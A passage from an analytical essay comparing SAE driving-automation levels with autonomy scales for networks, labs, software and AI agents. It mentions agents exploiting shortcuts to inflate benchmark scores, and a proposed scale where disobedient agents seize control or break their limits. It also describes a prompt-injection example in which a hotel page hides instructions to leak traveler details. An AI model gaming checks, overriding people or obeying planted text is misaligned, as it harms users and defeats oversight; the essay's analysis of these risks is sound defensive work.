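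The third set-up shows the main difference between the two schemes. The car alerts BASt's user before they take over, while the agent notifies this traveler after it has bought the ticket. Reviewing a car's decision the next day can't prevent a crash, but a traveler can often cancel a booking. Koopman's automated mode fits better because it leaves the task to the machine and the aftermath to a person, though it still works only for reversible actions.

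Koopman's scheme is also stricter about the fourth set-up. In his autonomous mode, the vehicle must alert people when it needs help and keep itself safe until they arrive. A booking agent that runs unattended overnight doesn't qualify if it can lose its login halfway through a purchase without alerting anyone.

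## Copies of the zero-to-five scale in networks, laboratories and software

Other industries copied the six levels while critics regrouped them for drivers. A faithful copy would keep five features of J3016: a defined task, a role for each party, someone responsible for fallback, operating limits, and level numbers that don't imply higher is better.

### Telecom networks

TM Forum, an industry association of telecom operators and their suppliers, published its own levels in May 2019. TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019) doesn't name SAE, but its list of purposes follows SAE's 2014 summary sheet almost word for word. SAE wanted to clarify what role drivers have in the dynamic driving task, and TM Forum wanted to clarify what role operators have in the "dynamic network operations task", which it didn't define.

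The table in TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) assigns each kind of work to people, the system or both.

| Work | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | People | Both | System | System | System | System |
| Awareness | People | Both | Both | System | System | System |
| Analysis | People | People | Both | Both | System | System |
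| Decision | People | People | People | Both | System | System |
| Intent (setting the goal) | People | People | People | People | Both | System |
| Where it applies | Not applicable | Select scenarios | Select scenarios | Select scenarios | Select scenarios | All scenarios |

The first four rows match the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, except that the last stage, carrying out the action, comes first. The last row serves the same purpose as SAE's operating limits, though *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) says that press releases rarely mention it.

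A scenario is one kind of work in one part of the network, such as managing faults in the radio network. An operator first chooses a scenario, then scores the tasks within it using a questionnaire. The level therefore applies to the scenario rather than the whole network, just as an SAE level applies to a driving automation feature rather than the whole car.

In June 2026, the Australian broadband company NBN Co and its supplier Ericsson earned a Level 4 validation for one such scenario, in which a weather condition bends radio signals and weakens wireless broadband. An AI agent predicts the problem, finds the cause and carries out a fix, which it can automatically undo. According to Telecoms Tech News, nobody needs to intervene in the standard workflow.

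The table has no row for fallback, which appears only in examples. In the blueprint's design for Level 4 fault management, for instance, the software notifies staff for "manual takeover (if necessary)". Under J3016, a feature that sometimes relied on a person for fallback would be Level 3.

### What operators claim

Validations of autonomous networks are now common. TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026) reports that TM Forum awarded more than 35 at one event in November 2026. Tanner's *DNB and Ericsson expand Level 4 autonomy to RAN fault management* reports that the Malaysian operator DNB added a Level 4 validation for managing radio faults the same month.

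Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that China Mobile credits Level 4 in its operations centers with cutting back-office maintenance labor by more than 30% and average repair times by 30%.

Estimates for whole companies vary widely:

- A TM Forum survey found 21% of respondents at Level 3 or above overall, and TM Forum puts most operators between Levels 2 and 3.
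- IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* finds that 6% run highly autonomous networks.
- Accenture puts 79% at Level 0 or 1.

Together, the first and third figures would leave nobody at Level 2. The surveys covered different companies, but an operator's overall level is also vague, because one operator may run dozens of scenarios at different levels. CCS Insight's *Practical AI-Powered Network Innovations at DTW Ignite 2025* adds that some operators exaggerate their grades while others understate them.

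To make the grades more reliable, TM Forum launched a service in 2025 that independently audits an operator's score, according to TelecomTV's *What's up with… Autonomous networks, DTW Ignite, network APIs*. This goes further than SAE, which lets the manufacturer assign the level. But TM Forum has also found its scoring tool too subjective and is working to improve it, according to Fierce Network.

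The network levels graded performance from the start, unlike J3016, which sets no performance standard. The 2019 paper attached a repair time to each level, from weeks at Level 0 to seconds at Level 4, and described Level 5 as "Services never fail". The 2024 blueprint includes an Indonesian operator's design for "Level 3.5", although J3016 rules out fractional levels.

### Self-driving laboratories

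In a self-driving laboratory, robots run experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. Jacob Beal and Miles Rogers adapted the car levels for biology in *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (2020). A 2025 review by Tobias and Wahab, *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, places existing laboratories on a similar scale.

At Level 1, machines help with individual tasks such as measuring liquids. At Level 2, software also helps plan experiments. A Level 3 laboratory completes at least one full cycle of experiment and analysis but needs a person to deal with anomalies. A Level 4 laboratory also revises its hypotheses and needs only general direction. A Level 5 laboratory would do all of a researcher's work. The review places several laboratories at Level 3 and none at Level 5. Its Level 4 examples are Adam, which investigated the functions of yeast genes,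 and Eve, which screens potential drugs.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 therefore depends mostly on scientific reasoning, whereas on SAE's scale it depends on who handles fallback. If a heated flask cracks overnight, the technician on call needs to know whether the laboratory will turn off the heat by itself, and can't infer that from the laboratory's ability to revise a hypothesis.

*Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) uses four named classes instead of numbered levels. In a "piecewise" system, a person carries results from the equipment to the software and sets up the next experiment the software selects, while a "closed-loop" system does both without a person. The names describe the person's work better than the numbers do, but they also leave out what happens after a failure.

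### Databases and code

Andy Pavlo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described levels for self-managing databases in *Make Your Database System Dream of Electric Sheep* (2021). The task, choosing settings and data structures that keep a database fast, is fairly well defined. At Level 1 the system makes suggestions, and at Level 2 it shares the work with a person. At Level 3, separate components adjust themselves without coordination. At Level 4 the system works from general directions and detects when it needs help, and at Level 5 it runs without help.

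Asking for help is a Level 4 ability in a database, whereas a car that depends on a person's answer is Level 3. An engineer used to one scale could easily expect too much or too little of a system rated on the other.

In *The Five Levels*, Shapiro (2026) divides programming with AI into levels. He writes that he has watched dozens of companies pass through the same ones. His levels run from 0 to 5, like SAE's, although he credits the idea to the US regulator's 2013 driving levels, which ran from 0 to 4.

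| Level | Shapiro's comparison | What the programmer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Spicy autocomplete" | Writes the code, accepting some suggestions |
| 1 | An intern | Hands over small, unimportant pieces and reviews them |
| 2 | A junior developer | Works alongside the AI and reads every line |
| 3 | A developer | Mostly reviews code that the AI has written |
| 4 | An engineering team | Writes specifications and plans, then checks the results |
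| 5 | A "dark factory" | Supplies specifications; nobody reads the code |

Unlike most copies of the SAE scale, this one defines the programmer's job clearly at every level. But it doesn't set operating limits, so a company that never reads the code for its lunch menu and one that never reads the code for a pacemaker are both at Level 5. It also doesn't specify who should step in when the agents get stuck.

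### Two agent scales that start from cars

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel name SAE as the source of their autonomy levels and call the person in charge the "principal". In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) starts from the levels of vehicle autonomy to argue that AI teammates should sometimes refuse instructions, as a guide dog refuses to lead its handler into traffic.

| Level | SAE | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Mirsky |
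|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System steers or controls speed | "a single automated task" | Supports what the person does |
| 2 | System does both; driver supervises | A range of tasks; principal ready to take control | Acts alone on "well-defined sub-tasks" |
| 3 | System drives; person responds to requests | Most tasks, with "input" on critical decisions | Full autonomy in some conditions, but "might ask the human to take over" |
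| 4 | System also handles fallback | All tasks "in certain circumstances" | Full autonomy "which the human can override" |
| 5 | No operating limits | All tasks "without oversight or control" | Full autonomy "in all conditions" |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set their levels by the number of tasks an agent can perform, while SAE divides the single task of driving into parts. Their Level 1 agent could perform a whole task by itself, such as sorting invoices, whereas an SAE Level 1 feature never does all of the driving.

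Level 4 on this scale keeps a form of operating limits but returns fallback to the human principal, who maintains oversight outside the specified circumstances. If a strike grounds the flights that a booking agent was arranging, the agent can still be Level 4 even if the traveler has to step in. An equivalent of SAE's Level 4 would have to leave the booking in a safe state even if the traveler never answered.

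Mirsky's Level 3 is closer to SAE's because the agent decides when to hand back control. In Mirsky's example, a surgical robot stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. This closely resembles SAE's request to intervene, but J3016 also requires the system to keep driving while it waits. Mirsky's definition doesn't cover what the robot does before the surgeon arrives.

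A second list in the same paper, for disobedient agents, reverses the handover. At Level 3, an agent that judges itself better at the task takes control from the person for a limited time. At Level 4, it may break its own limits, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. That may be right in a fire, but an SAE Level 4 feature is designed to stay within its limits, and people who work outside the fence could not rely on those limits if the robot were allowed to break them.

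### What the copies keep

| Scale | Defined task | Roles | Fallback | Operating limits | Levels that aren't grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TM Forum | Yes, once the operator picks a scenario | Partly; many tasks are shared | Only in examples | Yes, as "select scenarios" | No |
| Laboratories (Tobias and Wahab) | Loosely | Partly | Partly; a person handles anomalies at Level 3 | No | No |
| Databases (Pavlo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Partly; the system asks for help at Level 4 | No | No |
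| AI coding (Shapiro) | Loosely | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | No | Yes | Left to the person at Level 4 | At Level 4 | Mostly |
| Mirsky | No | Yes | At Level 3 | At Levels 3 and 4, loosely | Partly |

The six scales preserve SAE's roles better than its other features, since each describes at least part of what a person does. Four turn the levels into grades, three have no operating limits, and none keeps fallback in full. Even Cihon and colleagues, who list fallback among the features that distinguish SAE's levels, leave it out of their scoring table for agents.

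J3016 separates Levels 3, 4 and 5 only by fallback and operating limits, so leaving these out changes what the upper levels mean. Designers who copy the scale without them need other criteria to separate those levels. TM Forum uses analysis, decisions and goal-setting, the laboratory scale uses scientific reasoning, and Shapiro uses how much code anyone reads. Several of these criteria measure how capable or trusted the system is, which helps explain why the copies become grades.

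Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid part of this problem by not presenting the highest level on their scale as a recommendation. They write that full autonomy isn't a desirable goal unless the system's effects are contained and its capabilities are well aligned and limited.

### The same level, a different job

Two telecom systems at the same level can require different work from their staff. NBN Co's Level 4 system fixes a single weather problem, and its standard flow needs no human help. In TM Forum's blueprint, Level 4 fault management still requires people to review high-risk commands and take over some faults. A manager who staffed the second system like the first could leave high-risk commands with no one to review them.

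At Level 3, the gap can be wider because people and the system share the analysis and the decisions. The mobile standards body 3GPP uses a similar table. According to iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, the pattern of collaboration depends on the scenario, and the framework doesn't address it. One system could propose every repair and wait for an engineer to approve each one. Another could repair routine faults alone and leave the rest to an engineer, who would need to know which faults those are.

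Users of AI agents already have this difficulty. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and a level that doesn't assign responsibility for fallback can't help such users.

### The case for borrowing it

One good reason to borrow the scale is that most managers and officials have heard of "Level 4" cars, so they can follow a conversation about Level 4 networks without learning new terms. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also argue that without some gradation, rules may treat very different agents alike, and so burden harmless ones or leave dangerous ones unsupervised.

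*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites J3016 as proof that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. It turns the five user roles of Feng and colleagues into risk tiers: Levels 1 and 2 are low, 3 and 4 medium, and 5 high. The rule is easy for a company to apply, but it puts an unsupervised agent that only summarizes public news in the same top tier as one that can move money. ARC makes up for much of what a level leaves out by also scoring agents on twelve other dimensions, including which systems they can reach and whether their actions are reversible.

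Operators use the levels mainly to set targets. According to TM Forum, by 2024 more than a dozen had pledged to reach Level 4 in several parts of their networks between 2025 and 2027. Telecoms Tech News reports that 81% of operators now aim for Level 4 or above by 2030. Setting such targets requires ranking the levels, so SAE's rule against treating levels as grades would hinder this use.

A customer or regulator can't work out the staff's duties from the level number. Telecoms Tech News suggests asking which work and which part of the network a Level 4 claim covers, what falls outside the standard flow, and who is on duty when something does. The answers would provide the operating limits and the fallback, which the number doesn't include.

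## Where driving and open-ended software work differ

Adding operating limits and fallback would correct many of the agent scales modeled on J3016. But J3016 also relies on facts about driving that often have no equivalent in agent work, such as that people roughly agree on what a competent driver can do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think SAE's scale can be "helpfully adapted" to agents in general, and they profile a Waymo car alongside a chatbot and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. But besides autonomy, they also grade generality, goal complexity and efficacy, which is roughly how much an agent can affect the world. Every robotaxi moves one vehicle through traffic to an address, so these three properties vary little between cars and SAE can leave them out.

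### A competent human, but at what?

SAE defines Level 5 by what a typically skilled driver can handle. The comparison works because driving skill carries over from place to place, so someone who passes a test on one town's roads can usually drive in the next town.

Even for self-driving cars, someone has to choose which human drivers to use as the baseline. Waymo uses all drivers in the areas it serves, including drunk and tired ones. It has also tested its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The choice of baseline may matter less than expected. In an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86% fewer than recent-model human-driven cars.

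Agents have no obvious comparison group. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses skilled contractors with about five years' experience on average, mostly in software. They start each task without background knowledge of it, so METR compares them to a new hire. Someone who already knew the project could be much faster, so an agent that matches the contractor might still fall short of what an employer expects.

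An agent's skill also carries over less predictably from one task to another than a driving system's does. METR tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success on one two-hour task was therefore weak evidence that it would succeed on another.

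A developer can set a standard of competence by choosing one occupation, such as bookkeeping, since many occupations have exams and licenses that define competence. A scale that covers all agents still has no such standard, but the problem is limited because only Level 5 uses one.

### Miles, and the lack of an equivalent

Safety researchers can compare robotaxis with human drivers by crashes per mile. Waymo publishes its crash rates, using crash reports that it has to file with NHTSA. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

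| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers in the same areas |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The human injury figure includes an adjustment for unreported crashes. Without it, the figure would be about 2.6, still almost four times Waymo's.

IIHS's independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It finds 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, but only 35% in San Francisco. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies, which don't publish their miles, so it's unclear whether Zoox's ten such crashes are a good or bad record.

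Miles aren't a perfect unit either. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. If half of all its miles were empty, counting only miles with passengers would double its injury rate to 1.34, which is still far below the human rate. Some streets are also more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its cars drive. Waymo's cars still haven't driven far enough to compare deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance at the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

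Agents have no unit that works even this well. Suppose the booking agent arranges 1,000 trips, takes 40 actions on each and makes five serious mistakes. That is one mistake per 200 trips, or one per 8,000 actions. The developer could halve the per-action rate by having the agent take twice as many actions to do the same job.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR's measure is a partial substitute. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task, runs an agent on the task six times, and fits a curve that can be written like this:

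chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With b set to 1 for easy arithmetic, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

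Many uses of agents need reliability closer to 99%, but METR doesn't publish a figure for that level. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work unattended. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that the time a task takes humans doesn't convert evenly into difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

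The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Long tasks are a further problem because METR had few that the best models failed. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

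Test tasks are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies may define a task or success differently from METR, which could explain some of the gap. Still, a regulator couldn't use a unit this uncertain to compare products.

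A horizon also can't replace miles, because it doesn't measure how much an agent has been used. A company could measure use by counting completed jobs of one narrow kind, such as domestic flight bookings, and publishing the count alongside the mistakes. When METR (2026) updated its tests in January, it stressed the related need to define the range of tasks being measured. Counting jobs works for a booking agent, but a general-purpose agent does many kinds of work, and there is no good way to decide how many flight bookings equal one market report.

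### Driving is open-ended too

Defenders of the analogy can object that no one can list everything that happens on a road. A mattress falls off a truck, or a police officer waves traffic through a red light. They can argue that if a taxonomy works for driving despite such events, it should be able to work for agents too.

Fleet data strengthens this objection. Waymo points out that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so events that are rare for one driver, such as another car running a red light, happen to the fleet regularly. The cars' crash rates would be higher if they couldn't handle these events. Nobody has to list the rare events, because enough miles will include most of them. But this argument covers only conditions the cars have encountered, and Waymo's figures come from cities with little snow and exclude freeways.

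Driving can be unpredictable, but a car has only a few ways to respond to surprises. It can slow down, stop, steer around the obstacle or ask for help, and at least one of these is nearly always acceptable. An agent that finds two contradictory sales figures halfway through a report has no standard response. It might have to ask someone, pick one of the figures, or reconsider what the report is for, since the goal can shift during the work.

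Driving and open-ended software work differ in degree. A narrow agent that can always decline a job and pass it to a person is a lot like a robotaxi, so the SAE levels suit it fairly well as a template.

### When checking takes as long as the work

A passenger can see whether the car has reached the right address. The car may have run a red light on the way, so arriving doesn't prove that it drove well. But a crash is hard to miss, and a supervising driver can see the car drifting out of its lane.

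Checking an agent's work can take much more time. A traveler needs perhaps two minutes to check the date, price and name on a ticket. A manager who receives a 40-page market report may need three hours to trace its figures to their sources, and might have written the report in six. Agents' speed worsens the backlog of unchecked work. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

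METR's evaluations use tasks with success criteria that software can check, and the roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation should in theory take about a day. In practice they take at least one to two weeks, partly because of technical faults and partly because several people review any run in which the agent may have cheated. The review is necessary because, as Lassiter and Bent note, agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, and evaluations seldom catch this. METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when METR grades their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

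Some work is easy to check. Software can run tests and verify mathematical proofs written in a formal language. But code that passes its tests can still fail in ways they don't cover, as the 19 regressions in the Bun port showed.

Another model could check the work, though less reliably on the tasks where people most need help. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In a separate task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgment, which can't be checked automatically.

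This difference weakens the supervisor's role most. At Level 2, SAE can assign the driver to watch the road because doing so is feasible. If a developer assigns a user to check work that takes hours to check, the user is a supervisor in name only. Developers can fix this by accounting for checking time in the design, for example by having the agent cite a source for every figure or deliver a report in sections. If checking still takes nearly as long as doing the work, calling the product "supervised" is misleading.

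### Harm that arrives late or spreads

Crashes happen at a particular time and place, and police grade the injuries on a standard scale. Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category covers the top two grades of that scale, based on the worst injury to anyone in the crash, inside or outside the Waymo car. J3016 treats risk as crash risk, so a stopped car is usually safe.

An agent's mistakes have no common scale. A leaked passport number, a deleted database and a bad medical summary are hard to rank, and the people affected may never have dealt with the agent. Feng and colleagues list immediate harms, such as scams and leaks of private information, alongside gradual ones, such as people losing skills or the habit of critical thinking. An accountant's gradual loss of the ability to read a balance sheet would not appear in an incident report, because it does not happen on a particular day.

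The difference partly favors agents, because people can reverse many of an agent's mistakes, such as a wrong hotel booking. Cars can also cause widespread harm, as Waymo's did during San Francisco's blackout. But that harm was visible within hours, and the cars were all in one city.

Designers can adapt a scale to individual actions by recording whether each one is reversible and how many people it can affect, then requiring approval for the worst combinations. Some jobs will still have no safe point at which to stop. This approach also can't fix gradual harms, because they come from millions of people using agents that may each be working as designed, and a level assigned to one product can't reflect that combined effect.

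### After the sale

SAE assigns a level to a finished feature with a known design. An agent's design may soon change, because the company that supplies the underlying model can replace that model and a user can connect a new tool in a minute.

An agent's abilities can change a lot between model versions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two Claude models released two and a half months apart. METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a company that switched models couldn't have known how much more its agent could do.

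Cars also get remote updates, which is the best argument against treating the difference as fundamental. Cruise changed how its cars behave after a collision by updating their software. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions when it calculates crash rates, because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. A new version could therefore be worse than average for some time before the rates showed it. Waymo addresses this by assessing every new version against fixed criteria before release and using the crash rates later to check that process.

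Agent developers can copy this, and some already test each model before releasing it. They can less easily copy Waymo's control over the whole vehicle. A user can give a booking agent access to the company's bank account, whereas a passenger can't install a new steering system. Certificates like those Feng and colleagues propose would solve this problem if they also covered permissions, and the software could go back to asking for approval whenever something they cover changes. This would require no new technology, though it would inconvenience users.

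### Text written to mislead

Drivers can mostly trust what they see, because other road users generally follow the rules and the authorities put up the signs. An agent reads web pages, emails and files that anyone may have written, including people who want to misuse it. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in this material so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a hotel's web page might contain a hidden instruction for booking agents to send the traveler's details elsewhere.

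Software agents can obey a stranger's instructions by mistake, which undermines the roles in SAE's template. SAE says that driving systems obey their users, and it defines roles for a driver, a passenger and a remote assistant, but none for such a stranger. A user could be supervising an agent correctly and still not notice that someone else had changed its task.

Prompt injection also weakens the evidence from failure-free trials, because counting them works only if future problems resemble past ones. An attacker looks for a case that fails and then repeats it, so 3,000 bookings without a failure are little evidence that the next will succeed if somebody has since found a weakness. A single planted page can also mislead every agent that reads it.

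Self-driving cars also face deliberate interference. Protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and researchers have altered road signs to fool image-recognition software. But an attacker usually has to be there in person, can affect only a few cars at a time, and can generally stop a car but not control it.

Developers can train models to resist planted instructions, but they can't be sure that training will stop every attack. It is safer to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage with permissions that the model can't change. An agent without access to payroll records can't leak them, whatever instructions it reads. This protection is only partial, because the agent needs some access to be useful, and an attacker can misuse that access.

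### Who supervises an agent's agents

A car trip normally involves one vehicle and one driving system, so it is clear which system the automation level applies to and who has the user's duties. This can be less clear with software agents, because an agent may start other agents, give them instructions and collect their results.

Feng and colleagues allow for this by defining a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialist medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. The definition is consistent, but it means that a level doesn't guarantee a human in the user's role. At their Level 4, the user is an approver, so if an AI travel agent starts a hotel agent and approves its payments, the hotel agent is at Level 4 although no human has approved anything.

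Splitting work among agents can also hide errors. If five agents each do their part correctly 99% of the time, independently, the whole job succeeds about 95% of the time (0.99⁵), and someone reading the final answer may not know which agent made a mistake. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe problems that arise only when there are several agents, such as coordination failures, harmful competition and collusion.

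A robotaxi fleet is a partial counterexample, since dispatch software directs thousands of cars. The software sends cars to addresses, but it doesn't create new cars during a trip or decide how much authority each one gets.

Organizations have long dealt with delegation, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point to the legal rules on when someone acting for another person may delegate the work. A similar rule for software would prevent an agent from giving another agent more access than it has itself. A developer could also rate the whole group of agents by what reaches a person for approval, so the travel and hotel agents would count as unsupervised if the traveler approves nothing. These two measures fix most of the problems with the roles. They don't prevent collusion or competition between agents that belong to different companies, because nobody is responsible for the whole group.

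| Difference | Part of the template affected | Repair available? |
|---|---|---|
| No common human yardstick | The definition of Level 5 | Yes, for one occupation at a time |
| No equivalent of miles | Evidence that a system is reliable | Partly; count jobs of one narrow kind |
| Output that is costly to check | The supervisor's role | Partly; design the work for checking, or stop calling it supervised |
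| Delayed or widespread harm | Safe stopping and incident reports | For single actions, yes; for gradual harm, no |
| New models and tools after release | A level fixed by the finished design | Yes; tie the level to the version and its permissions |
| Text written to mislead | Roles, operating limits and test statistics | Partly; limit what a misled agent can do |
| Agents that direct agents | One system with one human user | Mostly, if one company runs the whole group |
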